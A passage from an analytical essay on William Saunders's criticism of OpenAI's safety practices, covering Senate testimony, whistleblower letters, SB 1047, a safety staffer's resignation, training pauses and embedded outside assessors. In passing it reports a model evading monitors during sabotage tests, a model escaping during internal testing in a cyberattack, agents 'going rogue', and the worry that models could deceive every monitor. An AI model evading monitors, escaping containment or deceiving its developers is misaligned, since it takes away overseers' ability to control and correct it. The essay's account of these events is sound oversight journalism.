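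Saunders did not grade any of OpenAI's models on this scale, but it makes his complaint about rigour somewhat more specific and suggests how he might judge Astra. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other safeguards, including monitoring and restricted access, are meant to catch what gets through. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to commit certain acts of sabotage. These tests and safeguards are much better than vibes, but they are closer to good patches than to the deep fix he wanted. Still, Saunders accepted that developers might never be able to bound the risk completely and would have to weigh it against the benefits, which for Astra include helping defenders find flaws before attackers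 do.

### The Manhattan Project as a warning

The essay draws much of its argument from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Saunders sometimes imagined himself as a physicist in the 1940s who joined to stop Hitler getting the bomb first, then watched the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki knowing he was partly responsible. He saw a similar danger in joining an AI company for the sake of safety, because the work can continue after the original reason for it has gone, even if it was a good one.

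Joseph Rotblat resigned when it became clear that Germany would not get the bomb, but most of his colleagues stayed. Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the American government to pursue the bomb, later organised a petition asking President Truman to offer Japan public terms of surrender before using it, but the petition never reached Truman. Saunders concluded that people should be wary of giving power to those who can't be held to account, and that anyone in a race should write down in advance the conditions for leaving it. He could "see no serious attempt" at OpenAI to follow his principles on racing, though he later added that one attempt at an alternative had failed but deserved partial credit.

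He also used the project as an example of care. Some of its scientists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they did calculations to check before the first test, in July 1945. Saunders wrote that he could have accepted the test given overwhelming evidence that it was safe, but that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the world would probably have been too high. He said the calculations had settled the matter beyond reasonable doubt. A reader corrected him, pointing out that Enrico Fermi and others had kept checking them until the day of the test. The correction makes his example less reassuring, because even physicists with a good theory went ahead with some doubt left.

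The comparison to the Manhattan Project is limited because that project's scientists were building a weapon during a war, while OpenAI sells a product that hundreds of millions of people find useful. It fits Saunders's worry about secrecy and control better than his worry about products, since the scientists were not rushing to please customers.

### Industry incentives and the three-year forecast

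Saunders told the senators that OpenAI's incentives to move fast "apply to the entire industry", and that every company wanted people to see it as the leader. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who testified beside him, explained how this affects careers. Employees don't get promoted for preventing bad headlines, so people who work on safety rise more slowly and have less chance to change how the company behaves.

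If so, replacing OpenAI's leaders would not be enough, because their successors would face the same competitors and investors. Saunders therefore asked Congress for independent testing before and after release, an oversight body, and legal protection for employees who report risks even when no law has been broken. He wanted the rules in place early because otherwise, he said, a company might spend billions of dollars on a system, discover a safety problem at the last minute, and badly want to ship it anyway.

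Saunders thought it plausible that AGI would arrive within three years, by September 2027. He told the senators that he had put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10% or more, though he expected it would probably take longer. Toner testified that many industry insiders thought human-level AI achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three.

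Saunders's reasons included o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days before the hearing. He said it had gone from failing to qualify for an international computing contest to winning a gold medal. This somewhat overstated the result. OpenAI's announcement said a version of o1 had scored around the middle of the field under the contestants' rules, and reached the gold-medal threshold only when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem.

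Progress since 2024 has made Saunders's forecast look less extreme than it may have sounded then. In September 2026 OpenAI said that Astra meaningfully approximates AGI, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), though it stopped just short of claiming to have met its own definition. Saunders's date is still some months away, and AGI arriving later would not prove him wrong, since he called it plausible by then rather than likely. He told the senators that they should prepare even if AGI took five or ten years.

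## How did OpenAI answer, and who has agreed or disagreed?

OpenAI does not seem to have publicly answered the Titanic remark. When the remark made news in July 2024, the company did not immediately respond to Benzinga's request for comment. It had already responded to the broader charge that it put products before safety when Jan Leike made it two months earlier.

### OpenAI's replies in 2024

On 18 May 2024, the day after Leike gave his reasons for leaving, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied on X. They wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time isn't easy, and that OpenAI's safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, they also said "we're not sure yet when we'll reach our safety bar for releases", and that it was fine if this delayed releases.

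Critics had some reason to doubt the promise, because OpenAI had announced GPT-4o only five days earlier, after the hurried tests that the Washington Post later described. OpenAI kept the promise in 2026, when it delayed parts of Astra's release. Axios wrote that the departures might be "the last gasp of dissent" over OpenAI's strategy of speed, but the Right to Warn letter appeared about two weeks later.

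OpenAI answered that letter in general terms. A spokeswoman told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record, believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. OpenAI also pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and its new Safety and Security Committee, but it did not adopt the letter's four requests.

The board had set up the committee on 28 May and given it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Altman was a member, so it was a weak answer to people who distrusted his judgement. On 16 September, the day before Saunders testified to the Senate, OpenAI made it a committee of independent directors, without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release over safety concerns.

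Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the committee in September 2026. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, from the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, quoted him as warning when he joined that the risk of rapid progress very soon leading to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control was too large to ignore. The committee therefore has at least one member who shares much of Saunders's concern, but its members are still OpenAI directors, and Saunders wanted people outside the company to have a say.

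On 22 July 2024, four Democratic senators and one independent sent Altman twelve questions (Schatz, Luján and colleagues, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI would honour its 20% computing pledge, whether it would promise not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, and whether government agencies could test its next model before release. On 1 August, Republican senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote separately to find out how many employees had asked to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them.

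Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the five senators on 31 July. Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, summarised parts of his reply in a letter to Altman the following week. Kwon said that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, that its handbook now prohibited retaliation against staff who raised concerns, and that the hotline had opened in March 2024. Saunders had resigned a month earlier, so he could not have used it as an employee.

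Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. They also asked whether the handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted. These were reasonable questions, since staff may not trust a hotline just because it exists. In the letter, they also raised a motive that Saunders had not emphasised. Altman reportedly held stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI, which might give him a personal reason to release products quickly.

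Altman wrote on X on 1 August that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". The original pledge was for research on controlling systems much smarter than people. "Safety efforts" could include much more, such as stopping people from misusing ChatGPT, so the new version was easier to meet. Altman also promised the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to OpenAI's next major model, and OpenAI and the institute signed a testing agreement later that month.

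### How others received the criticism

Most press coverage in July 2024 repeated Saunders's comparison without examining it, though Business Insider did ask about Apollo's accidents. Tangermann was sympathetic to Saunders but doubted that the danger was near, writing that an AI able to outwit a human was still far off and that the technology might not lead to anything. That doubt looks weaker since the release of Astra.

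Gary Marcus had a similar doubt but supported Saunders anyway. Over the summer of 2024 he spoke to three people who had left OpenAI since November. He found that they gave consistent accounts of broken promises and of losing faith in Altman and in the company's commitment to safety. Only Saunders went on the record, so readers could not check the other two accounts. Marcus did not expect AGI within a few years, while Saunders thought it at least somewhat plausible. They agreed that one person at the top of a company should not make decisions for everyone, and that outside bodies should have a strong say.

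This agreement matters because the case for outside oversight does not depend on Saunders's timetable. Before OpenAI reached GPT-6 in September 2026, Marcus imagined a dangerous version of it, "if we ever get there", that Altman could release over the objections of his lawyers, his engineers and perhaps even the board.

The Senate hearing drew interest from both parties. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account, lists questions from the Democrats Blumenthal, Durbin, Klobuchar and Padilla and the Republicans Hawley, Kennedy and Blackburn. The witnesses also answered the common objection that regulation would let China take the lead in AI. Helen Toner said China regulated its own AI companies heavily and was struggling to keep up with the United States for other reasons, including American export controls on chips.

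The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was encouraged that the witnesses agreed. Häggström (2024), *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, places Saunders and Toner among those who worry mainly about AI escaping human control, and the other two witnesses, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris, among those more concerned with present harms such as bias and deepfakes. The two camps often accuse each other of working on the wrong problems, but at the hearing both wanted regulation and whistleblower protection, and neither trusted the companies to regulate themselves.

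The Right to Warn letter met more resistance, some of it from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, a researcher there, supported some protection for whistleblowers but argued on X that the letter went much too far. He thought disclosing a leading AI company's secrets could be dangerous, and that the letter's proposals would let safety staff decide for themselves when to do it. He also expected product teams to stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they thought a colleague might later go public.

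The letter partly answers him by accepting that employees should use a company's anonymous channel first once a working one exists. His last point is harder to answer. Safety staff need their colleagues' trust to find out about problems early, and a broad right to disclose secrets could weaken that trust. But if employees may never disclose secrets, they can't warn the public when the company ignores a problem.

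### The dispute over SB 1047

In August 2024 Saunders and OpenAI took opposite sides on SB 1047, a California bill aimed at AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to publish safety plans, protected employees who reported serious risks to the state's Attorney General, and allowed penalties for some failures. OpenAI publicly opposed the bill on 21 August. It argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models because they affected national security and competitiveness, and that "a patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation.

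Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, replied the next day that they were "disappointed but not surprised". They argued that:

- Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful AI rules, and could override California's law if it ever did.
- OpenAI had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, so the main change would be that the public could hold it to them.
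- Developers had little reason to leave California, because the bill covered anyone doing business there. OpenAI had made a similar threat about the European Union's AI Act and had not left.

They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes and then concluded that the amended bill was probably worth having. Saunders told Marcus that OpenAI could have done the same months earlier, for example by proposing that the California law expire once a similar federal law existed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with how the two men had described its position.

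Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. Many people with no stake in OpenAI also opposed the bill, so opposition alone is poor evidence of bad faith. Saunders and Kokotajlo had a stronger case when they criticised how OpenAI opposed it. Altman had asked Congress for regulation in 2023, but when California proposed some, OpenAI said it preferred federal regulation and didn't propose a version of the bill it could accept.

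### Iterative deployment and David Robinson's resignation

OpenAI's best answer to Saunders is its long-standing case for iterative deployment, set out in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023 and again in a March 2025 statement on safety and alignment. OpenAI argues that nobody can predict in a laboratory all the ways people will use or misuse a system. By releasing each system while it is still fairly weak, the company can learn from its failures while they are small and apply the lessons to the next. Gradual release also gives governments and the public time to adapt. On this view, a company that kept its models secret for years and then released a far stronger one would be more like White Star, the Titanic's operator, because the first real test would come when everyone was already exposed to the risk.

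The argument depends on progress being gradual enough that current models fail in ways similar to future ones. OpenAI acknowledged this in its 2025 statement, which described how its thinking had changed. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and released it in stages over nine months. It thought then that AGI might arrive in a sudden jump, in which case it would make sense to be very cautious with even weak models. It later came to see AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and concluded that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. The GPT-2 release was very close to what Saunders later called a lifeboat, and OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse while it waited.

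Saunders and Kokotajlo, by contrast, wrote that two of OpenAI's early failures, GPT-4's premature test in India and the threats by Bing's chatbot, had caused no catastrophe "only because truly dangerous systems have not yet been built". If they are right, a record of small, fixable failures is weak evidence of what would happen in a large one.

David Robinson made much the same argument in October 2026 in an Atlantic essay explaining his resignation from OpenAI, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. During three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quoted him as writing that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety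 staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quoted him as calling his colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices" but were sprinting from one launch to the next.

Robinson accepted that trial and error had worked for ChatGPT, but objected that it guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more powerful. Wallstreetcn recounted one of his examples, from after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had already strengthened its safeguards. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not stop the run, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped it by hand.

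Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. Saunders admired the same quality in Apollo. Robinson wrote that, to his knowledge, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying or reactors from melting down. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that he did not think new laws would be enough by themselves, because he saw the problem as cultural.

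The nuclear comparison is limited because AI developers lack the kind of precise theory that Saunders ranked just below proof. Extra layers also help less if they share a weakness. For example, a model that can deceive its developers might be able to deceive every monitor in the same way. Robinson seems to have seen this difficulty, because he also wanted a new science for making sure that models act safely when nobody is watching, before anyone built significantly stronger ones.

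According to The Express Tribune, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was limiting its models' abilities to what it could handle safely, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. The spokesperson also said OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers. This response addresses the charge that OpenAI never slows down, but Robinson's main complaint was that it waits until something goes wrong to do so.

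The Hugging Face attack poses another problem for iterative deployment because it happened during an internal test. Releasing models gradually does nothing to contain one that escapes before release. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that the risks of internal development and testing were growing as its models improved.

### Pauses, firings and outside assessors

OpenAI did pause training, but the first pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources to safety, while ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) specified "some" training. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning (the stage in which developers reward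 a model for doing tasks well) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI was introducing monitoring intended to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. The monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as running the models it watched. Altman said he still expected to release new models soon, and that the pause would affect later ones. Some skeptical commenters online asked how anyone outside OpenAI could check that it had fixed the problems, and one suggested that "paused for safety" might become a convenient excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

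Outsiders could not easily rule out that the pause was only marketing, but the timing makes this less likely, because OpenAI had good reason to keep training. Liu reported that investors were already disappointed with the company's growth and that its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a single quarter.

A second pause followed in September. On the 27th, the Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models amid growing reports of AI agents going rogue. Days later, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had released at the start of the month, because the update had failed the company's own safety tests. By then, Altman had also backed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition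 called Pacing the Frontier.

At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had shared confidential information. They disputed this in an open letter to the company's safety bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking a story to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had been working with other companies to keep models' written reasoning readable enough for people to spot problems. Both said they had acted within the company's norms, and Balesni said he had kept his managers informed. Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's inbox that she had asked the company to remove, and had reported it within minutes.

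The case depends partly on what OpenAI's rules were, and the researchers say the company was still writing some of them during the investigation. OpenAI is entitled to protect its secrets, and Achiam's warning about disclosure applies here too. But safety researchers who must work with outsiders need to know what they may share, and suddenly firing three of them is likely to make the others more cautious.

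The letter also complicates Saunders's account of the company. Korbak and colleagues wrote that until the firings "we could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that OpenAI had encouraged them to consult independent experts. They were proud of the Hugging Face investigation. The two accounts can both be true, because the letter describes a later period and employees can be free to speak without being able to change a decision. Saunders had complained that people in power ignored his proposals, and Korbak and colleagues did not say how often OpenAI had followed their advice.

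They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to stop working with METR or to limit what outside auditors could see. On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Later in October METR published a review that found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company.

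The researchers' worst fear about METR therefore did not come true. The assessors can publish their own findings, which gives the public a source of information that did not exist when Saunders worked at OpenAI. But each assessor must agree on the scope of its work with OpenAI, and the company can remove confidential information from the reports and ask for a delay in publication. Saunders had asked Congress for independent testing and an oversight body set up by law, which a company could not withdraw from if it disliked the findings.
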